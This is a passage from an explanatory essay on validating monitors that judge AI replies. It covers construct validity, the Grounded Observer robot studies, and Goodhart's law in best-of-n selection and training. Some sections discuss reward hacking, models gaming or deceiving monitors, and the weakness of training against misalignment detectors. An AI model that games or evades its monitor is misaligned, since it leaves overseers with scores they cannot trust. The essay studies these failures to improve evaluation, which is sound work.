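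These reviews cover benchmarks, which compare models before release. They don't cover monitors, which judge individual turns and arguably need stronger evidence, because an error that averages out over a thousand benchmark questions can still spoil one user's conversation.

### Is appropriateness anything beyond ratings?

A skeptic could say that if appropriateness is whatever people rate as appropriate, a monitor only has to predict the ratings, and no further testing is needed. The psychologist Anne Anastasi similarly called it speculation to say that a test measures anything beyond its criterion.

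Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who tests whether counting the dots in a figure is a sign of compulsive rigidity, using a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist calls one patient rigid partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk, but straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the psychiatrist disagree, either could be wrong, because "rigid" means more than the impression a person makes on psychiatrists.

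A community's norm of appropriateness is different from five raters' scores, although the skeptic has a better case here because norms exist only as long as people hold them. Raters who mark down long replies without finishing them are misapplying their own norm, and would change their ratings if they read to the end. They could not make this mistake if there were nothing beyond the ratings.

The skeptic's position also implies that a five-point scale and a choice between two replies measure two different kinds of appropriateness, because on that view each procedure defines its own quality. Campbell and Fiske instead call for several procedures that differ as much as possible, and identify the concept with what the procedures' results have in common.

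A monitor could be more consistent than a tired rater, but if its scores permanently conflicted with a community's considered judgment, the judgment would have to take precedence. Some measures, such as thermometers, become better than the judgments that first supported them. People accepted thermometers because the readings matched their sense of hot and cold, and now trust the thermometer when the two conflict. But physicists had a theory of heat that didn't depend on anyone's sensations, whereas every theory of appropriateness depends on people's attitudes.

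### Does appropriateness cause the score?

The other challenge is that correlations are not enough to show validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because heat makes the mercury expand. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

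Appropriateness can exist in the required sense even though it depends on what people think. Prices depend on what people think too, and a rise in prices still causes a rise in a price index. But the developer has to say whose norms apply.

The causal condition is much harder for a cue to meet. The length of the robot's forecast contributed to its inappropriateness, not the other way around. On this view, word count would therefore not measure appropriateness, however well it predicted ratings.

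A developer can test the condition by giving the monitor the reply "How may I help you?" once after Alex says hello and once after he drops his pills. If the score stays the same, the difference in appropriateness did not affect it. Any monitor that receives only the reply must fail. A monitor that also receives the conversation might pass, but it could still be responding to the word "pills" rather than to Alex's need for help. The experiment therefore needs many different situations.

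Borsboom's definition seems too strict as a rule for which cues developers may use, because a cue that fails it can still help developers find bad replies. It is a good rule for naming scores. Adding an unrequested suggestion to a reply raises the count of unrequested suggestions, so the count can be a valid measure of unrequested advice. The developer can report it under that name and test in each new setting whether it predicts appropriateness.

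### Can validity be measured?

How well a monitor measures appropriateness can be partly quantified. Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on the share of a score's variance that reflects the intended concept. If a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then perhaps at least 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent.

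For the invented tone score, the same method gives a lower limit of 6 percent and an upper limit of 64 percent. The upper limit assumes that length is irrelevant to appropriateness, which is doubtful. The lower limit assumes that the correlation of 0.25 with the ratings comes from appropriateness, but nearly all of it could come from length.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers attempt any such estimate, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Developers should therefore publish the full matrix, the gain over word count and the results for each group. No single number can combine these results, because a monitor might cover the concept well but work badly for one dialect, and there is no formula for how much the good coverage makes up for the poor performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, likewise says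 that construct validity is "not a single binary property".

A developer therefore has to argue for a monitor's overall validity, using measurements as evidence. Ten encouraging correlations don't outweigh one sound experiment in which padding a reply doubles its score. The argument has to be about a particular use because, as Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The evidence might justify using a monitor to compare two versions of an assistant over thousands of turns, but not to judge a single reply.

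Until evidence supports the test, they would treat its results at most as suggestions to confirm by other means. For a monitor, that would mean sending flagged turns to a human reader and not yet using the flags to block or rewrite replies.

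## A monitor built on cues: the Grounded Observer

The Grounded Observer monitors replies without a human reader and can have one rewritten before the user hears it. Ramnauth and colleagues introduced it in December 2024 and extended the theory in May 2026. They describe the small-talk version in enough detail to check what its rules measure and what its tests showed.

### How a reply gets through

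A language model called the base model drafts a reply. Programs called feature extractors turn the draft, and sometimes the earlier conversation, into numbers. Rules called overlays compare these numbers with thresholds and produce a short description of any deviation, such as "tone is too polite", and a score for its size. A second language model, the observer, turns the descriptions into an instruction for the base model.

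The name comes from the transparent sheets people used to stack on overhead projectors. A developer can add, reorder or remove rules without retraining the underlying model. Ramnauth's team took the idea from a robotics method that let users change a robot's behavior in a simulated cooking task by adding temporary rules.

In their 2026 paper, Ramnauth and colleagues work through a rule about empathy. It applies only when the user seems frustrated, and it requires the reply to score at least 0.50 for empathy on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the user's estimated frustration is 0.82, which is high enough for the rule to apply, and the draft scores 0.21. So

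deviation = 0.50 − 0.21 = 0.29

Each rule also has a tolerance, the largest deviation it allows. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer rejects this draft. A draft scoring 0.47 deviates by 0.03 and passes, but it would fail if the developer had made the rule more rigid by setting the tolerance at 0.01.

The subtraction is easy, but the two scores it uses are hard to get right. For example, a program that counts emotional words would miss the hurt in Alex's remark about his son's card and would probably estimate his frustration as low. The empathy rule would then not apply, and a cheerful reply would go out unflagged. Similarly, if the extractor scores empathy by looking for phrases such as "I understand", a draft could pass by including one.

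After a small deviation, the reply goes out and the observer gives the base model advice for its next turn (implicit feedback). After a large one, the observer requires the base model to write a new draft (forced feedback). A developer can also supply stock replies for cases where no draft passes.

In theory, the rules remove every unacceptable reply and leave the relative chances of the others unchanged. Suppose the base model would answer Alex with an offer of news 60 percent of the time, with a friendly remark 30 percent of the time and with a forecast 10 percent of the time. If the rules exclude only the offer of news, the friendly remark rises to 75 percent and the forecast to 25 percent.

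The small-talk version is less strict. It limits redrafts to avoid long pauses, deciding partly at random whether to force one and stopping after three attempts, so a reply that badly breaks a rule can still go out. The 2024 paper claimed "behavioral guarantees", but the 2026 paper acknowledges that the framework provides no absolute ones.

### Five small-talk features

For small talk, the observer uses a few features of the draft instead of its full text. Ramnauth and colleagues took four qualities from research on casual conversation and added a check for offers of help.

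| Quality | What the software computes |
|---|---|
| Brevity | The number of tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes |
| Tone | A sentiment score from the VADER lexicon for the whole reply, combined with scores for its sentences |
| Specificity | Counts of named entities and descriptive words, relative to the most expected in a human reply |
| Coherence | The entropy of the reply's BERT embeddings, compared with the previous reply's |
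| Offers of help | The similarity of the reply's embeddings to those of words such as "help", "assist" and "information" |

The formula for tone is

*C* = *H* × *w*H + (1/*n*) × Σ *s*i × *w*i

*H* is VADER's score for the whole reply, *s*i is its score for each of the *n* sentences, and the *w*'s are weights. *C* runs from −1 to +1. The observer accepts replies that score −0.5 or higher and rejects those that score −0.75 or lower. The papers don't explain what happens to replies that score between these thresholds.

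Averaging can hide a hurtful sentence. Suppose all the weights are 0.5, the whole reply scores 0.6, and its three sentences score 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8. Then *C* is 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.43, well inside the accepted range, even though the second sentence would have failed on its own.

The rule also has no upper limit, so a robot that answered every remark with "Amazing! I love that!" would pass. The team had a reason to set one, because in 34 of the 150 baseline conversations the models intensified the emotion in what a volunteer had said. One volunteer complained that the bot was "exacerbating any positive or negative sentiments I conveyed".

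Coherence is the most complicated feature and probably the least convincing. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in its context, and entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The papers do not explain how the team got the probabilities needed to calculate entropy from the embeddings. More fundamentally, entropy measures variety, not subject matter. If Alex mentions the weekend, a reply about tax law could have the same entropy as one about fishing. Comparing the reply's embeddings directly with those of Alex's remark would better test whether the robot had stayed on the subject.

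Like the toy monitor's list of banned words, the check for offers of help ignores context, but it can also catch related words such as "support".

Minimal pairs are a problem here too, because the observer gets features instead of sentences. It would have to distinguish the two condolences to the grieving daughter mostly by a slight difference in their embeddings.

The features also cover only part of what the volunteers disliked. In 59 percent of the baseline conversations, the exchange ended abruptly or felt forced, often because the model had given the volunteer nothing to respond to. In 51 percent, the model asked several questions at once or jumped between topics. The coherence feature might catch some of the topic jumps, but no feature detects replies that leave the volunteer with nothing to respond to.

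The two assistants' ratings of conversational motives show a similar gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' replies averaged 0.31 for offering assistance and the volunteers' averaged 0. The volunteers' replies scored higher for expressing feelings or opinions (0.60 against 0.16) and for drawing the other person out (0.40 against 0.16). The rules limit the models' offers of assistance, but none of them requires a reply to express anything or show interest in the user, so a reply like "Sunny. 75 degrees. Bring a hat." would probably satisfy most of them.

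### Fifty conversations with the observer

The team built the system from two copies of GPT-3.5, one as the base model and one as the observer. The three volunteers from the baseline study held 50 conversations with it. Of its 250 replies, 106 (42.4 percent) received implicit feedback and 14 (5.6 percent) received forced feedback, which led to 23 redrafts. Raters found the replies more concise, more positive, more coherent and less specific than those of ChatGPT-3.5 in the baseline study. The quality of the replies also varied less.

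More than 94 percent of the replies were sent as first drafted, so redrafting can't explain much of the improvement. Most of it presumably came from advice that the base model carried into later turns. A much simpler system could repeat "keep it short and casual" after every turn without measuring anything. The study didn't test such a system, so it can't separate the benefit of the cues from that of frequent reminders.

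It is also unclear what prompt the base model was given. One of the 2024 papers quotes it as a single sentence about being a friendly companion who makes small talk. The other says the prompt also defined brevity, tone and the remaining criteria. If the shorter version is correct, the baseline models had no instruction to be brief, and the observer's advantage might disappear with a better prompt.

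The larger difficulty is that the outcome ratings covered brevity, tone, specificity and coherence, the same four qualities that the rules enforce. The ratings can therefore show whether the rules had their intended effect, but not whether the replies were more appropriate. The result still has some value because people rated the replies without knowing who had produced them. It shows that a limit on tokens and a count of named entities led to replies that readers also found shorter and less specific.

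The thresholds add to the overlap because the team estimated them from the baseline conversations, which involved the same three volunteers who later tested the system. The main outcome, "human-likeness", was the distance between ratings of the system's replies and ratings of the volunteers' own replies in the same conversation. A good result therefore means the system came closer to three particular people on four qualities. New volunteers would have made the test fairer.

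The result for tone is odd even on these terms. The team counts the observer's more positive tone as more human-like, but in the baseline study the three models together were already very slightly more positive than the volunteers. A more positive tone would bring the system closer to the volunteers only if ChatGPT-3.5 had been less positive than the other two models.

### The robot and its audiences

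The team next put both versions on Jibo, an 11-inch tabletop robot. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 45 held three conversations with each version, in random order, and afterward commented freely. Twenty-one disliked the base model's replies, calling them "rambling" or "like speaking to a wall". Twenty-three praised the observer version's replies as "relevant", "human-like" or "natural".

These comments are better evidence than the ratings because nobody had asked the participants about brevity or tone. Many brought up the base model's wordiness and constant offers of help on their own, which suggests that the rules target faults people notice. But the team sorted the comments informally, and the participants were mostly young volunteers from the local community.

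The team chose five participants at random and showed 100 people online a video of each one talking to both versions of the robot. The viewers rated the versions on ten-point scales and gave the observer version better ratings on every scale.

| Quality rated | Average advantage of the observer version |
|---|---|
| Casualness | 1.84 |
| Human-likeness | 1.53 |
| Naturalness | 1.50 |
| Responsiveness | 1.01 |

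These viewers had no part in building the rules, and the scales differ from the four criteria. The weak point is the small number of conversations. The statistical tests treat the 100 viewers as the sample, so they show that people like these would prefer the observer version in these five pairs of videos, but not that it would win in other conversations. Even if it won all five pairs, the result could be chance, because if each version were equally likely to win each pair, one or the other would win all five about 6 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵).

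Human-likeness also differs from appropriateness, since a more human-like robot could be less appropriate for some people. One viewer preferred the base model in most pairs because it behaved more like "an inanimate object that does not have feelings". A participant in the live study found it "a bit misleading" that the robot had eyes and lifelike movements but no experiences to share.

Nobody in these studies rated whether the robot's replies were appropriate. The closest measures are the viewers' ratings of casualness and naturalness. Ramnauth and colleagues nevertheless write that the observer led to more "socially appropriate" interactions. They may be right, and the comments suggest so, but they are inferring appropriateness from other qualities. Independent judges could still rate the appropriateness of the robot's replies in the 150 conversations the team recorded.

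### Practice at home

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, used the observer in a more demanding setting. Twenty-five autistic adults kept a robot at home for about a week to practice small talk, and held 2,114 conversations in total. The robot chatted with them, gave feedback after each conversation, and summed up at the end of each session.

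Participants started 34 percent of the conversations in their first session and 64 percent in their last. They made eye contact in 24 percent of turns at first and 51 percent at the end. The study had no control group, and participants may have got used to the robot, so the team makes no strong claim that the training worked.

Here the observer rejected far more drafts than in the chatbot study. Of 9,870 replies, 65 percent needed at least one redraft, 21 percent needed a second and 1 percent needed a third. If each new draft had been as likely to fail as the first, 42 percent would have needed a second and 27 percent a third, so the feedback did help the model satisfy the rules.

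The monitor's feedback also caused new faults. Most first drafts failed for being too long or too specific, while second drafts failed mainly on coherence. The team thinks the first round of feedback made some replies too terse and less coherent. The robot's turns also grew longer during the study, even though length was the most common reason for rejecting a draft.

Forced feedback rose from 5.6 percent in the chatbot version to 65 percent in the home version, and the paper doesn't explain why. The rules may have been stricter, or the conversations harder. A developer who had planned for the chatbot version's delays and errors would have badly underestimated those of the home version.

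The study also used the observer's metrics to score the participants. The metrics flagged 2,421 of their replies as too wordy and 1,223 as too specific, and the robot advised people to broaden their replies in 37 percent of sessions. Of the replies flagged as too specific, 85 percent came after the third session, compared with about 66 percent if they had been spread evenly across the average of 8.9 sessions. Ramnauth and colleagues interpret the longer, more detailed replies as a sign that people were growing more comfortable with the robot.

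If they are right, the robot was telling people to say less just as they were opening up. The advice may still have been useful, because 20 of 50 autistic adults in an earlier survey had said they wanted to get better at talking about general topics. But the score reflected only that the cue was a fault by the standards of small talk, not that it was also a good sign for the relationship.

Some participants already said too little. The paper opens with an invented office conversation in which an autistic man answers a friendly question with "Monday is okay" and later doesn't answer at all. The brevity rule, as the 2024 papers describe it, sets only a maximum, so neither the short answer nor the silence would break it.

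Other participants talked about being bullied at work or losing a relative. The rules for small talk favor a short, light and unspecific reply, which could be hurtful in these conversations. The observer also produced advice to be more positive in 12 percent of sessions. The paper doesn't report whether these included any of the sessions about bullying or loss.

Even ordinary details led to errors. When one man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot began asking about cheeses. A named-entity counter would have counted the name, but the robot's error was in interpreting it.

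In interviews, 18 participants and 10 caregivers described progress that did not show up in the metrics. One parent said their son now understood turn-taking better, and another said their daughter had begun asking questions at the dinner table. These reports could be too favorable, since the families had volunteered for the study, but they concern the conversations the training was meant to improve.

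Cues seem to have worked best for deciding whether to speak at all. If the camera detected two or more people and the microphone picked up live conversation rather than a television, the robot skipped the session. Detecting that other people are talking in the room is much easier than detecting whether a reply is kind. Still, the team found that faces on television and reflections in mirrors sometimes confused the robot about where to look, and that irregular pauses or unusual intonation could make it misunderstand the user.

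### When interrupting a child is right

The hardest setting for rules about manners was a public school's de-escalation room, where staff take children who are angry, panicked or overwhelmed. The robot spent a month there. The pupils ranged from kindergarten to fifth grade, and some had diagnoses such as autism or post-traumatic stress disorder. The robot offered small talk, breathing exercises, drawing and storytelling. It was meant to help children return to class sooner, so a long conversation did not indicate success.

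Ramnauth and colleagues gave each activity its own observer and rules, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or switch activities. Much of the content came from templates, so the important cues were about timing and behavior, such as long silences, repeated refusals, rapid changes of topic and fixation on a single subject. If a child seemed fixated, for instance, the system could switch from conversation to the breathing activity.

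Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child mid-sentence, end a conversation or insist on a different activity. The school team considers interruption justified when a child is stuck in a loop that worsens their distress. They call it a "protective override", by analogy with a safety controller that takes over from a robot's normal one. Most people would call these actions rude, and researchers often treat them as mistakes. In one condition of *Calling for Backup* (2026), a study of how children deal with robot failures, the robot interrupts children's answers, which the paper labels a "social error".

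A monitor that counted interruptions would give the robot a lower score in both studies. Rewarding interruptions instead wouldn't help, because most are still rude. The monitor also has to account for the child's state and the purpose of each interruption.

The same reasoning applies to other manners. *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that withholds the location of the car keys from a user with dementia who might try to drive. This would be a failure on a measure of helpfulness. It also suggests that a teaching robot might pause before answering so that the student has time to think.

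Timing is also an ambiguous cue. Adults in the small-talk study described the observer version's pauses as thoughtful, but the school team warns that a late reply to an upset child can seem dismissive.

The argument for overrides is sound in principle, but it depends on detecting the child's state, which is difficult. Suppose a girl keeps returning to what another pupil did to her at recess. She may be stuck, in which case a breathing exercise could help, or she may be repeating herself because no adult has listened yet, in which case an interruption would cut her off again. Her repetition and refusal to change the subject could look the same in both cases. Someone who knows her would have to judge which it was, preferably by reviewing a log of each interruption and the cues that triggered it.

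The 2026 paper describes the design of the school system and leaves the results to a separate publication. It gives no figures on how quickly children calmed down or how often an interruption helped. It makes a good case that breaking a surface norm can be right, but it doesn't show that this robot did so at the right moments.

### The team's defense

Ramnauth and her colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They argue that faults such as unwanted advice are easier to detect than good small talk, so a set of loose rules against such faults can keep a conversation within bounds without dictating what the robot says.

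Many of the complaints about the baseline models concerned such faults, which supports this. But a reply can avoid every listed fault and still make for poor conversation. The team also says that the boundaries of small talk are stable enough across contexts and cultures to build rules on. Their home study is evidence against relying on that stability, because detailed replies there may have been a sign of trust.

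The team responds to the lack of comparisons by calling the deployments "existence proofs", meant to show that such a system can run by itself with real users over extended periods, not that the observer beats other methods. This is a fair description, because the home robots completed 225 sessions without a researcher in the room, which is an engineering achievement. The sessions show that the rules can be enforced, but they don't establish whether the rules are the right ones.

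All the deployments used models older than GPT-4o. The team argues that more capable models make outside checks more necessary, because they can do more things that need checking. That is plausible for an agent that acts in the world, but for small talk the need may have shrunk. One could test this by asking a current model to keep its replies short and casual, then seeing whether it still drifts into sounding like a help desk.

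The best argument for the design is that its rules are explicit, so people can find the gaps in them. When a model learns good manners through training, nobody can directly read what it has learned. With the Grounded Observer, a critic can point to a particular feature or threshold, and the developer can change it without retraining anything. In the school, the team could also trace a failure to the wrong choice of activity or to poor conduct during it.

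The published description omits the token limit and the weights in the tone formula, but it shows that the tone rule has no upper limit. Adding an upper limit would take one line of code, but to choose its value, the team would need people to judge when a reply becomes too cheerful, and for whom.

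## Why selecting on a cue can weaken its link to conduct

A tone rule with no upper limit does little harm as long as the tone score doesn't influence the model's replies. But if a developer starts sending users the highest-scoring replies, users will get gushing replies more often, and the average score will rise.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He had noticed that when a central bank chose one measure of the money supply to guide policy, that measure's relation to the rest of the economy tended to break down. He made the remark partly as a joke, in a footnote. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open research, traces the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to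 be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on British universities.

The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school program in Texarkana paid contractors based on how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

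Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for saying "I understand". Goodhart's law predicts that the phrase will stop distinguishing good replies from bad ones. Under Campbell's law, the conversations may also get worse, because users have to read the phrase in every reply.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that nobody had formally stated Goodhart's law and similar laws, and that people use them to describe several different failures. They distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Choosing among existing replies is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires someone to intervene, and an adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals.

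### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Suppose the care-home robot drafts 16 replies to Alex, and a program sends the one with the most pleasant words. Some drafts score high because they are kind, and others because they mention a neighbor called Joy. The program can't tell these apart, so it selects for both. This is regressional failure, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players on height alone.

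The loss is easy to calculate if both variables are normally distributed. Let the cue correlate with appropriateness at 0.39, the average in the 1992 thin-slice meta-analysis. (That figure came from human judgments, so it is probably generous for a word count.) The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Appropriateness rises by 0.39 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the cue, so the expected gain is

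0.39 × 1.77 = 0.69

The score therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of about two and a half. The improvement is still real, but about 23 percent of the chosen replies would be less appropriate than the robot's average reply.

Selection also weakens the correlation, because the selected replies have a narrower range of cue scores. Among the sixteenth of replies with the most pleasant words, the cue would correlate with appropriateness at only about 0.16. A developer who saw only those replies might conclude that the cue was nearly useless, even though selecting on it had helped.

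Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". They study a proxy that differs from a goal by some error, and they increase the pressure by keeping only cases where the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero while the goal keeps rising. The same thing happens in the example of the 16 replies, even though the error varies more than the goal, because the correlation is positive.

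Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four kinds of failure to deal with, since a developer who knows the correlation can discount the score and expect a gain of 0.69 instead of 1.77.

### When more warmth makes things worse

The calculation assumed that appropriateness rises with the cue in a straight line. Suppose instead that

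appropriateness = 0.4*x* − 0.15*x*²

where *x* is a reply's warmth in standard deviations from the average, and zero on the left is the appropriateness of a reply with average warmth. At first, more warmth helps. Appropriateness peaks near *x* = 1.3, at about 0.27, and then declines. Past *x* = 2.7 it is below its starting level, so the reply is less appropriate than one of average warmth. A robot that answers a remark about the weekend with "What a beautiful, wonderful thing to share with me!" would be somewhere in that region.

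The next table shows what happens when a program picks the warmest of several drafts.

| Drafts to choose from | Average warmth of the winner | Appropriateness if the relation is a straight line | Appropriateness if it is the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.26 | −0.30 |

With the curve, a single random draft averages −0.15 because very cold and very warm replies both lose points. Choosing among 8 or 16 drafts improves on that average, but choosing among 1,000 gives a worse result than taking one at random.

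A developer with ratings of 500 ordinary replies could easily miss the downturn. If appropriateness has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with warmth is 0.40 for the curve and 0.39 for the straight line. Only about two of the 500 replies would be warm enough for appropriateness to fall below its starting level.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure and describe two ways it can happen. In one, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the developer has fitted a formula that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve. In the other, the relation itself changes at some point. For example, the first one or two apologies might each improve a reply a little, but beyond a certain number they might make it read as sarcasm. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because a system's behavior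 can change sharply with little warning.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyze the same procedure, which engineers call best-of-*n*, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They conclude that as the number of drafts grows, true quality only rises, only falls, rises and then falls (as in the table), or falls and then rises. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general, since a curve with several humps could make quality change direction several times. Their conclusion does hold for a curve with one hump, like the one for warmth.

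A developer can limit the selection pressure by choosing from fewer drafts, or by choosing at random with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. One method for finding the best setting requires true quality scores for a sample of replies, so a developer using it would still have to ask people for ratings.

### Changing the cue directly

An assistant that has followed Alex's story is likely to use his son's name and to say something apt about him. Following the story causes both. If a developer adds code that inserts the son's name into every reply, the name appears more often, but the replies are no more apt. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure, and their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't change what the pupils have learned.

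Adversarial failure involves someone else's interests. Suppose a care-home chain pays its robot supplier for every conversation that scores highly on the monitor. The supplier could program the robot to steer residents toward the weather and away from grief, where replies tend to score lower. The average score would rise, but a resident whose wife had just died would find it harder to talk about her. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

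Gaming can happen without anyone wanting to beat the test, as the robot's 16 drafts show. The robot wrote them all before the program computed any scores, so none of them could have been an attempt to score well. The winner's score is still likely to be too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, even if every bidder is honest.

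Training can also weaken a cue's link to conduct without any intent on the model's part. It makes whatever came with high scores more likely, including habits unrelated to the developer's reason for choosing the score. Intent would still matter, because a model that deliberately deceived its monitor would be alarming in itself and might find the monitor's weak points sooner.

### Four ways to use a monitor

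The danger depends on how strongly the score affects what the assistant says. A developer can record the score, reject replies that fail, give the model written feedback, or train the model on the score. Each of these uses generally has a stronger effect than the one before it.

Recording a cue applies no selection pressure as long as nobody acts on the log, so the correlation between the cue and conduct stays the same. But if a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best logged score, the developer is already selecting on the cue, just as if they had chosen among drafts by score.

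Rejecting a draft applies limited pressure when the model writes another without being told why. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with whole AI systems. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every AI that fails and tries another idea at random, each attempt is equally likely to produce an aligned AI that passes or a misaligned one that passes (0.10 × 0.90 = 0.90 × 0.10), so the first to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the AI to pass, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays near 10 percent.

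The same reasoning applies to replies. The earlier monitor catches 80 percent of inappropriate turns and flags 10 percent of appropriate ones. If 2 percent of drafts are inappropriate, only about 0.45 percent of those that pass the monitor will be inappropriate.

That figure assumes that faults occur at random, so each new draft has another chance of being good. One reader of the post objected that training ideas might succeed or fail together, and replies may do so too. If the model always misunderstands something Alex says, every draft will be inappropriate, and the program will reject drafts until the monitor misses one. Sending the conversation to a person after two or three failures would be safer than drafting indefinitely.

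Written feedback is riskier because it reveals what the monitor checks for. The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first one who can is a real French speaker. Bob announces the sentence in advance on a poster, so the first person to pass can look up the translation on ChatGPT. Telling a model that its reply was too long is a little like Bob's poster, because the model can cut words without becoming better to talk to. For example, the Grounded Observer's feedback apparently made some second drafts terse and less coherent.

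Training applies the most pressure because it changes the model itself over many examples, and the change carries over to every later conversation. Researchers have seen trained models exploit surface qualities, but some cues are harder to fake than others. The post calls training against a misalignment detector "doomed", which is too strong as a general rule for cues because its example assumes that the test is easy to circumvent.

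The order of the four uses is approximate, since picking the best of 1,000 drafts can do more damage than one mild piece of advice. A response to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, also argues that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for what the developer wants, so the developer should train on some and hold others back. For instance, she could train on reply length and use human ratings of appropriateness to check the result, but she would need another check if she trained on those ratings too.

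### Cues that are part of good conduct

Brevity in small talk is a constitutive cue, meaning that being brief is part of behaving well. If someone cuts a 60-word answer about the weekend to 12 words and keeps the friendly remark, the listener is better off. An apology phrase is an accompanying cue. It occurs alongside good conduct because people who have noticed a mistake tend to say "I'm sorry", but adding the phrase to a reply that ignores the mistake does not repair it.

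Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make a similar distinction for people who respond to a scoring rule. In their example, a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. But if skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without changing their skill. Miller and colleagues define improvement as a rise in the quality the score is meant to measure, and say a rule encourages gaming if it produces no such rise on average.

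They also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Correlations alone usually can't settle that, so a developer needs experiments like the one with padded replies. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) suggests another source of evidence, since the ways people adapt to a scoring rule can reveal which features affect the outcome. Similarly, a developer could let a test assistant optimize one cue at a time, away from real users, and see which cues raise the ratings.

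Even a constitutive cue, one that is itself part of appropriate conduct, improves conduct only within limits. Brevity helps up to a point, but a reply that is too short, such as "Sunny. 75 degrees. Bring a hat.", is curt. Brevity is also only one part of appropriateness, so a model selected for brevity may drop the other parts. A cue can also be constitutive in one setting and not in another. For example, a resident who asks how to take a new medicine needs a full answer, and a short one could be dangerous.

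An apology can also be part of appropriate conduct itself, because someone who has been wronged is often owed one. But the apology has to refer to what happened, and a program that counts the word "sorry" does not check that.

### Will any proxy be gamed?

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that some forms of the problem described by Goodhart's law are unavoidable, and under selection an imperfect score will overstate the improvement. The improvement can still be real, as the gain of 0.69 shows. The stronger claim that optimizing any proxy eventually does no good or does harm is false under several conditions, although people often cite Goodhart's law as if every proxy must fail.

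One remedy is to select only weakly on the cue. On the warmth curve, choosing among eight drafts is safe, but choosing among 1,000 isn't. The developer has to know roughly where the curve turns, and that point differs for each cue and setting.

Another option is to use a bounded target. Under a 20-word limit, for example, a program gains nothing by cutting a reply from 20 words to three. If a program with 1,000 drafts picked the one whose warmth was closest to 1.3, appropriateness would average about 0.27, compared with −0.30 for the warmest draft. But a bound controls only the cue it applies to, so a reply can be 12 words long and moderately warm but still irrelevant.

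A proxy can also remain useful if faking the cue is harder than improving the conduct. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the scoring rule uses only a feature that is an effect of the true quality and not a cause of it. Applicants still improve if changing that feature together with its cause takes less effort than changing it alone. In a conversation, a program might check whether a reply correctly recalls something the user said 40 turns earlier. The model can't do this without using the earlier conversation, and using it probably improves the rest of the reply too. A check for whether the reply repeats the user's last sentence would be much easier to pass without any such improvement.

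The size of the errors matters when selection pressure is very strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is enormous. If huge errors are rare compared with huge successes, even extreme scores mostly reflect real quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results getting steadily worse as huge errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal.

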